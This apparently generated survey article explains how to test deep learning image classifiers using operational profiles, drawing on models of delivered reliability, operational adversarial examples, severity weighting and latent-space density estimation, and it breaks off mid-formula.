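# Testing deep learning systems where they will be used: test generation guided by operational profiles

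## Operational profiles, failures in use and adversarial examples

An operational profile is a probability distribution over the inputs that a system will receive in real use. Software engineers have used such distributions since at least the 1980s to decide how to allocate a testing budget. More recently, researchers have tried the same with deep learning systems, which are many-layered neural networks that learn a task from examples. A tester can produce thousands of inputs that a neural network gets wrong, but many of them may never occur in use, and fixing those doesn't help users. Test generation guided by an operational profile therefore looks for inputs that are both likely to occur and likely to cause a failure. Most of the early experiments used small image classifiers.

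### How a small change can flip a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one or more per pixel, and computes a score for each class it has learned. A classifier of handwritten digits computes ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and outputs the digit with the highest score. A classifier misclassifies an image when the highest-scoring class is not the true one, meaning the one a careful human observer would choose.

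Some misclassifications have an obvious cause, such as a smudge, but others result from changes that a person would hardly notice. In an invented example, a picture has 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and the score for "7" minus the score for "1" is a weighted sum of the 784 brightness values, with every weight either +0.1 or −0.1. Shifting each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that lowers this difference reduces it by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 1.6. If the difference was 1.5, the classifier now outputs "1" instead of "7".

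If the same 784 shifts have random signs, as camera noise might, most of them cancel and the lead typically moves by about 0.06. A perturbation chosen by an algorithm can therefore flip a label that noise of equal size would practically never flip. This suggests that the failures that are easiest to compute may differ from those that users encounter.

Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often behave roughly like one when the input changes only slightly. To find the harmful direction, a tester computes the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the output gets worse, and its gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and how strongly.

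An adversarial example is an input that the model classifies differently from a nearby, correctly classified input. "Nearby" usually means inside a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original picture. With the most common choice of distance, no pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, which was 0.02 in the example above. The true label might change somewhere inside the ball, in which case a different output would not be an error. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) rely on an earlier observation that, in real image data sets, pictures with different true labels lie at least a distance 2r apart, where r is some three to seven times the usual radius of a norm ball. They then assume that a small enough ball contains only one true label. This assumption is plausible for photographs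 of distinct objects.

They also warn against treating stability as reliability. A classifier that labels every picture "dogs" is perfectly robust, since no perturbation changes its output, but it is useless. Robustness contributes to reliability only where the stable output is also correct.

### Weighing failures by how often they occur

It makes sense to speak of a trained classifier's probability of failure, even though the classifier normally gives the same output every time it receives the same picture. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain why this is so for ordinary programs. Nobody can predict with certainty which inputs a program will receive in use, or know beforehand which untried inputs will make it fail, so failures occur unpredictably even though the program is deterministic.

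Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1997), in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, put this into a formula. Let Q(t) be the probability that the next input is t, with all these probabilities summing to one, and let F(t) be 1 if the system fails on t and 0 if it succeeds. Then

$$\text{failure probability} = \sum_{t} Q(t)\,F(t).$$

It is the chance that the system gives a wrong output on one input drawn from the operational profile. Researchers often treat pixel values as continuous, so for images an integral replaces the sum. Zhao and colleagues call the result the probability of misclassification per input.

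Consider an invented camera that sorts plastic bottles from glass at a recycling plant and only ever meets four inputs.

| Input | Output | Probability in summer | Probability in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact bottle | correct | 0.900 | 0.70 |
| Crushed bottle | wrong | 0.080 | 0.06 |
| Bottle with its label torn off | wrong | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| Frosted bottle | wrong | 0.005 | 0.23 |

In summer the failure probability is 0.08 + 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.10. Suppose one team of testers finds and repairs the torn-label and frost failures, another finds and repairs only the crushed-bottle failure, and the repairs do no other harm. The first team leaves a failure probability of 0.08, and the second leaves 0.02. In winter the original failure probability is 0.30, and the order reverses, with the first team's repairs leaving 0.06 and the second's leaving 0.24. The reliability of the same classifier,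 and the value of each repair, therefore depend on the operational profile.

In practice, nobody has the "output" column for every possible picture. Frankl and colleagues remark that a developer who had it could fix the failures without testing. Testers therefore estimate the failure probability, most simply by drawing a random sample from the profile and taking the share that fails. The accuracy figure usually reported for a classifier is an estimate of this kind, but it describes reliability in use only if the test set resembles the operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues caution that it may not. Developers normally collect balanced training data so that the model performs well on every class, whereas some classes can be much more common than others in real use.

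The formula also leaves out the severity of failures. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, state that the "importance" of a bug means only its contribution to unreliability, not its consequences. A traffic-light classifier that outputs "green" for a red light endangers people, while the opposite error mostly causes delays. Testers can apply the calculation separately to each level of severity, but someone must define the levels first.

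### Musa's profiles and Adams's rare faults

The idea of testing according to use predates the article that deep learning researchers generally cite for it, Musa (1993), *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*. IBM's Cleanroom process, as Mills, Dyer and Linger (1987) describe it in *Cleanroom Software Engineering*, already required a probability distribution over scenarios of use, from which testers calculated certified reliability figures. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs gave an overview of the operational profile in *The operational profile in software reliability engineering* (Musa, 1992). His 1993 article presented a systematic way to determine a profile and to allocate development effort on the basis of use.

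Musa (1999) illustrated operational profiles with a call-forwarding product and listed its operations with their probabilities, including 0.18 for a voice call to someone without a pager who answers, 0.17 for the same call without an answer, and 0.15 for a fax. A tester who wants to imitate real use would therefore make about 15 in every 100 tests fax calls. An image classifier's profile is a distribution over pictures, which is much harder to write down than a list of operations.

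Weighting by operational profile may make an enormous difference in conventional software. In a 1984 study in IBM's research journal, Edward Adams modelled how often individual defects cause problems for users. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites the study as evidence that, in some systems, about a third of the bugs would appear only after 5,000 years of execution at the pace of users' day-to-day operation. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repairs comes from a relatively small number of defects that cause problems often and come to light early in the life of the code.

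The figure deserves some caution because it comes from a data set that Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, calls tiny. He adds that it is one of the few public data sets with any record of usage, which exists because IBM charged its customers by machine use. The data also describe conventional programs from four decades ago, and a neural network's failures may not be divided between common and rare inputs in the same proportions. But for neural networks too, if failures differ greatly in how often they occur, a count of failures is a poor guide to what users will experience.

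Debug testing looks for failures so that developers can fix them, however often they would occur in use. Operational testing draws inputs at random from the operational profile and records any failures. Frankl and colleagues explain that debug testing may find more failures but can waste effort on negligible ones. Operational testing tends to find the frequent failures first and also yields an estimate of reliability, provided that the profile is representative. In their mathematical comparison, each method does better in some cases.

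### Operational adversarial examples

Zhao and his colleagues at the University of Liverpool brought this older argument to deep learning. Many methods already existed for finding adversarial examples, and some favoured realistic ones, but Zhao and his colleagues argued that the state-of-the-art debug testing methods ignored the operational profile. They considered it misleading to reveal as many adversarial examples as possible on a limited budget, because many may be as rare in use as the 5,000-year bug. They proposed looking instead for operational adversarial examples, which have a relatively high chance of occurring in future use.

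Operational adversarial examples are a narrower class than realistic ones, because some realistic inputs rarely occur in use. A picture of a bottle taken through a thin film of frost on the lens is realistic, but it will hardly ever occur at a plant in the tropics. If the classifier fails on it there, the failure is genuine but nearly irrelevant. The definition sets no threshold for "relatively high", so the boundary of the class is a matter of degree and depends on the application.

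An ideal profile would give the probability of every picture, but Zhao and colleagues concede that testers may have no sound estimate at so fine a grain. Testers may be able to estimate only how likely a small cell of inputs is, for instance a norm ball around a natural picture. Within each cell, Zhao and colleagues replace the missing probabilities with naturalness, a numerical measure of how realistic an altered picture looks. This is in some tension with their own argument that realistic inputs are not necessarily frequent. The compromise is reasonable if the cells are small and the profile has already identified the right ones, but it makes whether a test is "operational" depend partly on a judgement about appearance.

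The method's remaining component is the gradient of the loss. Sampling tests from the profile, and using naturalness to fill in the detail, would be operational testing, which is inefficient at finding failures. If one input in 10,000 fails, a tester needs 10,000 inputs on average to see a single failure. Following the gradient finds failures much faster, but the tests are no longer a random sample from the profile. The proposed method is therefore a form of debug testing that takes the profile into account.

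Adversarial examples can arise from ordinary conditions as well as from attackers. Zhao and colleagues consider only benign perturbations from natural environments, because they regard a probability distribution over inputs as a poor model of an attacker's behaviour. This restriction makes sense because an attacker picks inputs that cause failures, however rare those inputs are in ordinary use. A very low failure probability under the ordinary operational profile is therefore no evidence of security.

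### A loop of five steps

To find operational adversarial examples and make use of them, the 2021 paper sets out a procedure in five steps:

1. Learn the operational profile and synthesise a data set from it. Since the training data may not match future use, the authors expect that testers will need high-fidelity simulation and data augmentation (the making of altered copies of existing data) on top of the conventional ways of building a profile.
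2. Choose seeds, the existing inputs around which the new tests will lie. A weighted sampling scheme should favour inputs from dense areas of the profile that are also in failure-prone areas of the input space.
3. Generate tests near each seed with a fuzzing algorithm, an automated search that tries many altered versions of an input, and let naturalness guide the search.
4. Retrain the model on the adversarial examples that the tests have revealed. Existing methods of adversarial training ignore the profile, so the authors want one that takes it into account and is still cheap to run.
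5. Assess the delivered reliability, that is, the reliability of the system after testing and repair, as its users will experience it.

If the reliability is below the required level, the assessment should indicate how to adjust the choice of seeds and the search around them, and steps 2 to 5 begin again. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a wrong profile leads to seeds in the wrong places, and the final assessment may well not reveal the error if it relies on the same profile.

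The paper presents a design and reports no experiments. Its stated criterion for success is reaching the same reliability with significantly fewer test cases than existing methods need. A later method, hierarchical distribution-aware (HDA) testing, implemented the choice of seeds and the search near them.

That criterion is stricter than the usual one. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) reviewed the distribution-aware testing methods of the time, which use a model of the data to steer test generation, and judged that all of them aimed to detect as many adversarial examples as possible. A method can find many adversarial examples and still miss the failures that matter most for reliability, like the team that repaired the torn label and the frost in summer. A method that claims to follow the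 operational profile should therefore be judged by whether it finds those failures, rather than by how many failures it finds.

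## Deciding which failures are worth finding

Judging whether testers have found the failures that matter requires knowing how reliable the system is after developers repair what the tests revealed. Earlier comparisons of testing methods mostly measured the probability that a set of tests would reveal at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues objected that this measure is a poor guide to reliability, because some failures occur far more often in use than others. In their model, the better method is the one that leaves the system less likely to fail after testing and repair.

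### The model and its assumptions

The model treats a program as a function that takes one input and always produces the same single output for it. An image classifier fits this description better than many conventional programs, because it usually keeps no memory from one picture to the next.

The model's basic unit is the failure region, a set of failing inputs that a single repair fixes. Frankl and colleagues avoided the more familiar word "fault", meaning the mistake in the code that causes a failure, because they saw no objective way to count faults. Two programmers may repair the same failure with different changes, and a third may find one change that removes two sets of failures that had seemed unrelated. Whether a given input fails before or after a change, however, is a matter of fact.

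The formulas below rest on five assumptions:

- Testers recognise every failure that a test produces.
- Every repair removes the whole failure region and breaks nothing that worked before.
- All testers respond to a given failure with the same repair, so the regions are properties of the program and not of the tester.
- No input belongs to two regions.
- Testers choose each test independently of the others, from a fixed distribution.

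Frankl and colleagues assumed identical, successful repairs so that they could study the choice of tests separately from the skill of the people making repairs. They considered this assumption unrealistic, especially for highly reliable programs.

### How much unreliability testing leaves behind

Let q be the probability that an input in real use falls into a given failure region. Operational testing draws each test at random from the operational profile, so each test hits the region with probability q. If t now stands for the number of tests, they all miss the region with probability (1 − q)^t. In that case the region remains and contributes q to the failure probability. Otherwise a developer has repaired it, and it contributes nothing. Its expected contribution after testing is therefore q(1 − q)^t.

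Expected values add up, so with several regions the expected failure probability left after operational testing is

$$\sum_i q_i\,(1-q_i)^t.$$

In debug testing, testers draw their inputs from some other distribution, which they hope contains more failures. Let d be the chance that one such test hits a given region. The region survives t tests with probability (1 − d)^t, but if it survives it still contributes q, because users don't change their behaviour when testers do. The expected failure probability left is

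$$\sum_i q_i\,(1-d_i)^t.$$

The expected number of regions found is the sum of 1 − (1 − d)^t over all regions. The terms in this sum are not weighted by q, so a method can find many regions and still improve reliability only a little.

Profile-guided testing falls under the second formula. Its users try to make d large in the regions where q is large, instead of accepting d = q or ignoring q. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) look for a similar compromise between exposing a neural network's failures and representing real use in *Operation is the hardest teacher*.

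### When each kind of testing wins

With a single failure region, debug testing leaves a lower failure probability than operational testing exactly when d, the chance that a debug test hits the region, is greater than q, the chance that an operational test does. If the tests differ in cost and d and q are small, debug testing does better when d times the number of debug tests the budget allows is greater than q times the number of operational tests it allows. To be worth choosing, a debug test that costs five times as much as an operational test must be more than five times as likely to hit the region.

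When there are several failure regions, debug testing is certain to do better on average than operational testing if it is more likely to hit each region than actual use is. Frankl and colleagues suspect that programmers who trust debug testing usually believe something like this condition holds. They call it a very strong assumption, since a tester may be good at finding odd cases and bad at noticing a common one.

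They also asked how a tester should divide attention between regions when the sum of all the detection rates d is fixed. The best division never gives a region a higher detection rate than another region that is used more often. A tester with only one test should concentrate entirely on the most frequent region, but with more tests it becomes worthwhile to give rarer regions some attention. The best division makes q(1 − d)^(t−1) equal for all regions that receive any attention. This quantity is proportional to the gain from raising d slightly, so when it is equal across these regions, shifting attention between them doesn't help. As the number of tests grows without limit, the best detection rates become equal.

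How closely testers should follow the profile therefore depends on their budget. Copying the profile is optimal when all regions are equally frequent and the total is the same as in operational testing, but not in general.

Many debug testers divide the inputs into categories and run the same number of tests in each, as with a balanced test set that has equally many pictures of every class for an image classifier. With ten classes and 300 tests, each class gets 30. Operational testing would instead run about three tests in a class that makes up 1% of use and about 120 in a class that makes up 40%. If there is only one failure region, the balanced set is better when that region lies in the rare class, and operational testing is better when it lies in the common one.

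### One large region and fifty small ones

A hypothetical classifier has one large failure region with q = 0.01 and fifty small ones with q = 0.00001 each. Its failure probability before testing is 0.01 + 50 × 0.00001 = 0.0105. Three teams run 300 tests each. The first uses operational testing, the second uses a debug method that is good at finding the small regions, and the third uses a profile-guided method.

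| Method | Chance that one test hits the large region | Chance that one test hits a given small region | Regions found | Failure probability left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1.1 | 0.00099 |
| Debug | 0.001 | 0.01 | 48 | 0.0074 |
| Profile-guided | 0.02 | 0.001 | 14 | 0.0004 |

In operational testing, the large region survives with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049, and contributes about 0.00049. The small regions almost all survive and together contribute nearly 0.0005. In debug testing, the large region survives with probability 0.999^300, or about 0.74, and contributes 0.0074, while the small ones contribute about 0.00002. In profile-guided testing, the large region contributes about 0.00002 and the small ones about 0.00037.

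The debug team finds 48 of the 51 regions but removes only 29% of the failure probability, while the operational team typically finds one region and removes 91%. Frankl and colleagues call the debug team's situation the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures and appear to be succeeding, but reliability hardly improves.

The profile-guided team removes 96%, but only because the example gives it good detection rates. If its profile were wrong and it had only a 0.001 chance per test of hitting the large region, it would leave about 0.0078, which is worse than either other team. To match operational testing, it needs a chance of at least 0.0092 per test on that region. Most of the benefit therefore depends on whether the profile directs tests to the right region.

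The ranking also depends on the number of tests. After about 3,000 tests, the debug team would match the operational team, because even a chance of 0.001 per test makes it likely that so many tests will find the large region. After 10,000 tests, the debug team would have removed practically everything, whereas the operational team would still leave about 0.00045. A computer can quickly run 10,000 pictures through a small classifier, but the profile can still matter because the practical number of tests may be much smaller where a person has to check each label or developers can only deal with a few failures.

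Frankl and colleagues also constructed a case in which operational testing is better at revealing failures but debug testing delivers better reliability. It has one region with q = 0.001, which debug testers find easily, and nineteen with q = 0.0001 each, which they almost never find. After 400 tests, operational testing has the better chance of having revealed a failure (0.69 against 0.64), but debug testing leaves slightly less unreliability (0.00226 against 0.00250). By 10,000 tests, operational testing leaves less unreliability (0.0007 against 0.0019). Frankl and colleagues concede that the case looks contrived.

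### Why the average is not enough

All of these figures are averages over many imagined rounds of testing, whereas a developer delivers one system. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* (Pizza and Strigini, 1998) illustrates the difference with two hypothetical methods. Method A is better on average, leaving a failure probability of 0.01 compared with 0.015 for method B. However, if the system's failure probability must not exceed 0.025, method A misses this requirement with probability 0.04 and method B with probability 0.00082, which is about fifty times lower. A buyer who cares about the requirement should therefore prefer B.

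Frankl and colleagues give a similar example that shows how the trouble can arise. A program has one failure region with q = 0.01 and five with q = 0.001, and its failure probability must fall from 0.015 to 0.01 or lower. The debug tester runs one test in each of six categories, with a 50% chance of hitting each small region and a 1% chance of hitting the large one. The operational tester also runs six tests. The debug tester has a 97% chance of finding at least one failure, against 9% for the operational tester, and leaves a lower average failure probability (0.0124 against 0.0144). Even so, the debug tester is less likely to reach the target (4.1% against 5.8%). Reaching it requires finding either the large region or all five small ones, and only one of the debug tester's tests can hit the large region, while any of the operational tester's six can.

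Pizza and Strigini add that testers choose a method before they know which failures the program contains. They therefore modelled a population of similar programs, in which each possible failure region is present with some probability. One example has ten possible large regions (q = 0.002, each present in 10% of programs) and twenty small ones (q = 0.00002, each present in 90%). For each region that is present, a debug test has a probability of 0.000135 of hitting it.

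After 16,384 tests, debug and operational testing leave the same average failure probability, about 0.00026, but about 10% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large failure region, while practically none of the operationally tested ones do. After twice as many tests, the average failure probability is almost seven times lower with debug testing than with operational testing, yet 1.2% of the debug-tested programs still contain a large failure region.

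This problem remains even when the tester knows where failures can occur. In another of their examples, an ideal debugger knows the exact borders of all 52 possible failure regions but not which are frequent in use. After 40 tests, the two methods reach the same average, but 21% of the debugger's programs still contain a large failure region, compared with 3.5% with operational testing.

Pizza and Strigini offer their general conclusions as conjectures because they worked through only a few examples. But their mechanism is plausible. Operational testing is very unlikely to leave a failure region that users would hit often, because the tests would hit it often too. Something similar may apply to neural networks, since two networks that start training from different random weights can end up making different mistakes. Reporting only the average improvement from profile-guided testing could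 hide the few networks in which the testing missed a large failure region.

### How well the model fits neural networks

Developers usually repair a neural network by retraining it, which can change many weights at once. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a misclassification does not necessarily imply a bug, because no trained model guarantees complete accuracy. There may be no particular mistake to correct, and so no obvious set of inputs that a correction would fix.

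Researchers have tried to recover something like failure regions by grouping similar failures. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2021) cluster misclassified images. They use an existing image network, VGG-16, to extract visual features from each image, then compress the features and look for dense groups. They assume that failures in different groups have different causes, and they call the resulting number of faults an approximation.

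*CAFD* (2026), a paper on finding faults with models that process both images and text, still uses this approach because a single fault can make many inputs fail, so two test sets with equally many failures may reveal very different numbers of faults. It cites Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who observed that failures within a group shared a root cause. That observation supports the grouping but does not meet the requirements of the delivered-reliability model, in which a failure region contains the inputs that one repair removes. A group contains pictures that look alike to another network, so retraining on a few of them may fix only some of the rest and may also fix failures elsewhere.

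The borders of the regions are also unclear. According to *TopoMap* (2025), a paper on mapping the input space of deep learning systems, no existing study of the nature of deep learning faults had tried to characterise the parts of the input space that trigger them.

This weakens the model's predictions more than it weakens the goal. The failure probability is the total probability of all failing inputs, so its definition doesn't depend on regions. A researcher can estimate it before and after retraining without knowing where any region begins or ends. The regions are necessary only for predicting which method will lower the failure probability more.

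The assumption of perfect repair needs a larger correction. Suppose that retraining removes only a share s of each region that the tests found, and that it breaks other inputs with a total probability g in use. The expected failure probability left then becomes

$$\sum_i q_i\left[1-s\left(1-(1-d_i)^t\right)\right]+g.$$

In the example with fifty small regions, suppose s is 0.8 and g is zero. Operational testing then leaves about 0.0029, debug testing 0.0080 and profile-guided testing 0.0024. The order is unchanged, but the guided method leaves only about a sixth less than operational testing, compared with 60% less under perfect repair. The gap is smaller because the unrepaired fifth of the large region accounts for most of both results. If g is 0.01, even the guided method leaves about 0.012, which makes the classifier worse than it was before testing.

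Such side effects can occur. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025) notes that retraining does not always correct the desired defects. You, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, compared 16 repair methods and found no single method that repaired best, improved accuracy and preserved the network's other properties. Conventional software also has imperfect repairs. Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006), in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*, warn that its reliability estimates tend to be optimistic when they assume instantaneous and perfect debugging.

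Failures can also be difficult to recognise. If altering a picture changes its true label, the classifier's apparent failure is a correct answer, and retraining on the old label would teach it a mistake. Such false failures increase the number of failures a method reports and may reduce the delivered reliability.

### Rare catastrophes

The failure probability ignores severity, so a region with a probability of 0.00001 counts one thousandth as much as a region with a probability of 0.01, even if its failures could kill someone. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), which itself favours operational testing of neural networks, lists three usual reasons for debug testing: the need to find rare bugs in highly reliable systems, the lack of a precise profile, and the belief that software should be correct in every context.

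Frankl and colleagues accept much of this. If all the remaining failures together have a probability of one in ten million, 10,000 operational tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing any of them. Debug testing is then the only method that might improve the system further. It may still find nothing, or find only failures so rare that fixing them is pointless.

The natural answer to the objection is to multiply the probability of each failure region by c, the severity of a failure there. The aim is then to minimise the expected severity per input, which after testing is the sum of c × q(1 − d)^t over all failure regions.

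Suppose the classifier with fifty-one regions reads traffic lights. In the large region, it reads green lights as red when it rains, which causes a short delay with a severity of 1. In one of the small regions, it reads red lights as green when the sun is low, which has a severity of 10,000. Failures in the other small regions each have a severity of 1.

The rain failures contribute 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 to the expected cost, and the rarer low-sun failures contribute ten times as much, 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1. After 300 tests with perfect repair, operational testing leaves an expected cost of about 0.10, profile-guided testing 0.074 and debug testing 0.012. Debug testing was by far the worst of the three when only frequency counted, but it now leaves about a sixth of the expected cost that profile-guided testing does.

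A guided method can take the costs into account too. If its users raise the chance of hitting the low-sun region to 0.02 per test, the same as for the large region, the expected cost falls to about 0.0006. The answer to the objection is therefore that testers should look where the product of probability and cost is high, even if failures there are rare. They don't need exact costs for this. In the example, any cost above 1,000 makes the low-sun region more important than the rain region.

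Someone still has to estimate roughly how severe each kind of failure would be. *Software Reliability Theory* describes the common practice of defining severity levels such as catastrophic, major and minor, based on money, human life and damage to property, and adds that the definitions vary from system to system. Many image data sets have no such levels. DISTRREP, one of the repair methods that You and colleagues compared, gives priority to the riskiest misclassifications. They applied it to pictures of objects by treating the vehicle classes as important, but not to their data sets of handwritten digits and faces, which had no comparable ranking of classes.

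Weighting cannot make up for ignorance about rare events. If 10,000 recorded inputs include none from the low-sun region, its true probability could plausibly be as high as 0.0003, thirty times the figure in the example, which would raise the expected cost from 0.1 to 3. The most serious failures often have the least certain probabilities, so their weights may be little more than guesses, and a danger nobody has thought of gets no weight.

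Weighting failures by severity also requires testers to decide how many minor harms equal one serious harm. If a fatal misreading has a weight of 10,000, it counts as much as 10,000 short delays, and reasonable people may reject any such number. Testers can avoid this comparison by setting a separate limit for each level of severity, such as at most one catastrophic failure in a hundred million inputs. But then they have to show that the system meets the limit. To show this with 95% confidence, they would need about 300 million operational tests without a catastrophic failure. Frankl and colleagues conclude that debug testing cannot demonstrate such extreme reliability even if it achieves it, and that the operational testing needed to demonstrate it is infeasible.

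### Attackers

The model also assumes that the operational profile q does not depend on which inputs cause failures, and an attacker violates this assumption. If developers repair one region, the attacker can move to another, so q partly depends on the testing and repair it was meant to guide.

Giving attacks a high severity weight doesn't solve this. In the example, profile-guided testing leaves about 37 failure regions, which ordinary users would hit less than once in 2,500 inputs. An attacker who can search through inputs may need only one of them, so debug testing, which leaves about three, only makes the search harder. The risk from an attacker depends on whether a failing input is within reach and how much effort it takes to find.

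This supports Zhao and colleagues' decision to leave attackers out of their method, but it also means a system exposed to attack needs additional tests with their own budget. Those tests should look for the worst input an attacker could produce, for instance anywhere within a norm ball, even if no ordinary user would submit it.

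## Estimating the operational profile

Profile-guided testing needs a good estimate of the profile, which is hard to obtain for pictures. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a camera may never take exactly the same picture twice, so counting how often each picture occurs would not help. Testers need data that resemble future use and a way to estimate from them the probabilities of pictures that nobody has recorded.

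### Logs, simulations and training sets

The most direct source for estimating the profile is a log of inputs from the system in use, or from an earlier product that did the same job. The log doesn't need labels, because the profile describes which inputs arrive, not whether the classifier handles them correctly. According to Dong and colleagues, this makes such data manageable to collect.

If testers can sort the inputs into categories, the simplest estimate of a category's probability is its share of the log. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, put an interval around this share. If m of M logged inputs belong to the category, the interval runs from

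$$\frac{m}{s+M}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{m+s}{s+M}.$$

Here s is the weight given to the tester's opinions before seeing the log, measured as a number of imaginary inputs. The lower end of the interval comes from putting all the imaginary inputs in other categories, and the upper end comes from putting them all in this one. With s = 2, a log of 50 inputs with 10 in the category gives an interval from 0.19 to 0.23. With the same s, a log of 5,000 inputs with 1,000 in the category gives an interval only 0.0004 wide.

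These intervals understate the real uncertainty because they reflect only the choice of prior opinion. A category with a true probability of 0.2 could easily have anywhere from 5 to 15 of the 50 entries by chance. Tunctürk and colleagues also did not test the formula in their case study, where they declared a profile of 20% and 80% for two categories instead of estimating one.

A new product has no usage log, and even a long log has gaps. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, notes that deployment records may contain few examples of important groups of tasks and that recorded feedback may be selective. Zhao suggests using a set of plausible profiles where exact frequencies would be hard to defend.

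Simulation can fill some of the gaps. Dong and colleagues simulated an underwater inspection robot in a model of their laboratory's wave tank, with six objects to recognise, such as a pipe and an oil barrel. Random noise made the data differ between repeated missions. A simulator makes estimation easier because an engineer may know roughly how often the water is murky but not how probable a particular picture is. But the simulated pictures then follow whatever frequencies the engineer chose. Dong and colleagues set conditions for using simulation, including justifiable fidelity, sufficient coverage of scenarios and at least some real-world testing to validate it.

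The easiest option is to estimate the operational profile from the training set. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, which introduced HDA testing, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) fitted their distribution to the training images of public data sets. But developers often balance training sets on purpose, so these sets may not reflect how often each kind of input occurs in use.

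### Correcting a balanced data set

Suppose a classifier sorts plastic bottles from glass ones, and its developers test it on 500 pictures of each. It misclassifies 10 plastic and 60 glass bottles, so it fails on 7% of the test set. But if 90% of the bottles in use are plastic, the failure probability in use is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.03. Developers who relied on the balanced test set to decide what to repair would also give too much weight to glass, which accounts for 86% of the failures in the test set but only 40% of those in use.

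Dong and colleagues mention adding weights to data points as one way to make a data set represent the profile. For classes, the right weight is easy to derive. Let π be a class's share of use and τ its share of the data set. Each picture in class c then receives the weight

$$w_c=\frac{\pi_c}{\tau_c},$$

and the estimated failure probability becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_{c(i)}\,F(x_i)=\sum_c \pi_c\,e_c,$$

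where n is the number of pictures, c(i) is the class of picture i, F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and e is the error rate within a class. In the example, a plastic bottle has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and a glass one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted number of failures is 10 × 1.8 + 60 × 0.2 = 30 in 1,000, which is the correct 3%.

An unlabelled log is not quite enough to estimate the share of each class in use. Testers can label a random sample of the log, or they can count the classifier's outputs and correct for its known error rates. In the example, the classifier would label 10.6% of the bottles "glass", made up of 8.8% that are glass and 1.8% that are plastic. Subtracting the 2% error rate on plastic and dividing by 0.88 − 0.02 recovers the true share of 10%. This correction works only if the error rates in use match those in the test set. If the testers can say only that glass makes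 up between 5% and 20% of the bottles in use, the failure probability lies between 2.5% and 4%.

Reweighting classes cannot correct differences within a class. If 5% of the plastic bottles in the data set are crushed but half of those at the plant are, every plastic bottle still gets the weight 1.8, and the estimate is wrong. The testers could split the class by whether bottles are crushed, whether they are wet and how well they are lit, but each category would soon have too few pictures. The latent-density method tries to avoid defining categories.

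### From images to a density in latent space

Dividing the input space into equal cells and counting the data in each works well in two dimensions. Dong and colleagues did something close to this for a data set of points in a square, using a grid of 250 by 250 cells. For images with 3,072 pixel values, even two cells per dimension would make 2 to the power of 3,072 cells, practically all of them empty. HDA testing therefore compresses the images first.

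It does so with a variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, its coordinates in latent space, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. For each latent dimension, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, which define a Gaussian distribution rather than a single point. During training, the decoder receives a random draw from this distribution, so it has to learn to rebuild similar images from neighbouring points.

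The training loss has two parts. The reconstruction loss measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the encoder's Gaussians depart from a common reference distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. Without the divergence term, the encoder could shrink its Gaussians almost to points and scatter them widely, and points in the space between them would not decode to meaningful images. Huang and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight.

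A kernel density estimate turns the encoded images into a density. It places a small hill, called a kernel, over each data point and averages the hills, so the result is high where many points lie close together. Usually the tester has to choose the width of the hills. HDA testing takes the widths from the encoder, in four steps:

1. Train the variational autoencoder on the training images.
2. Encode each training image i and record its mean μ and standard deviation σ in every latent dimension.
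3. Average the resulting Gaussians to obtain the density at any latent point z:

$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_{\sigma_i}(z-\mu_i),$$

where K is a Gaussian kernel with the widths σ.

4. Encode each candidate image and read off the density at its latent point.

Suppose there is one latent dimension and three training images, whose Gaussians have means of 0, 0.5 and 4 and standard deviations of 1. At z = 0.25, halfway between the first two means, the Gaussians have heights of 0.387, 0.387 and almost 0, so the density, which is their average, is about 0.26. At z = 4, only the isolated third image contributes much, and the density is about 0.13.

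A later step of HDA testing uses this density to help rank seeds. The equation gives every training image the same weight, 1/n, so the density reflects the class balance of the training set. CIFAR-10, for example, has as many images of frogs as of lorries. A tester who knows how often each class occurs in use could replace 1/n with w/n, where w is the weight given above for the image's class.

### Evidence from five image data sets

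Huang and colleagues checked the fitted density on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN), animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They drew 1,000 points from the density, decoded them into images and compared these with the training images. As a baseline, they did the same with points spread uniformly over the latent space.

Their measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes both sets of images through Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognise objects, and compares the features that come out. If m and m′ are the mean features of the two sets and C and C′ their covariance matrices, which record how the features vary together, then

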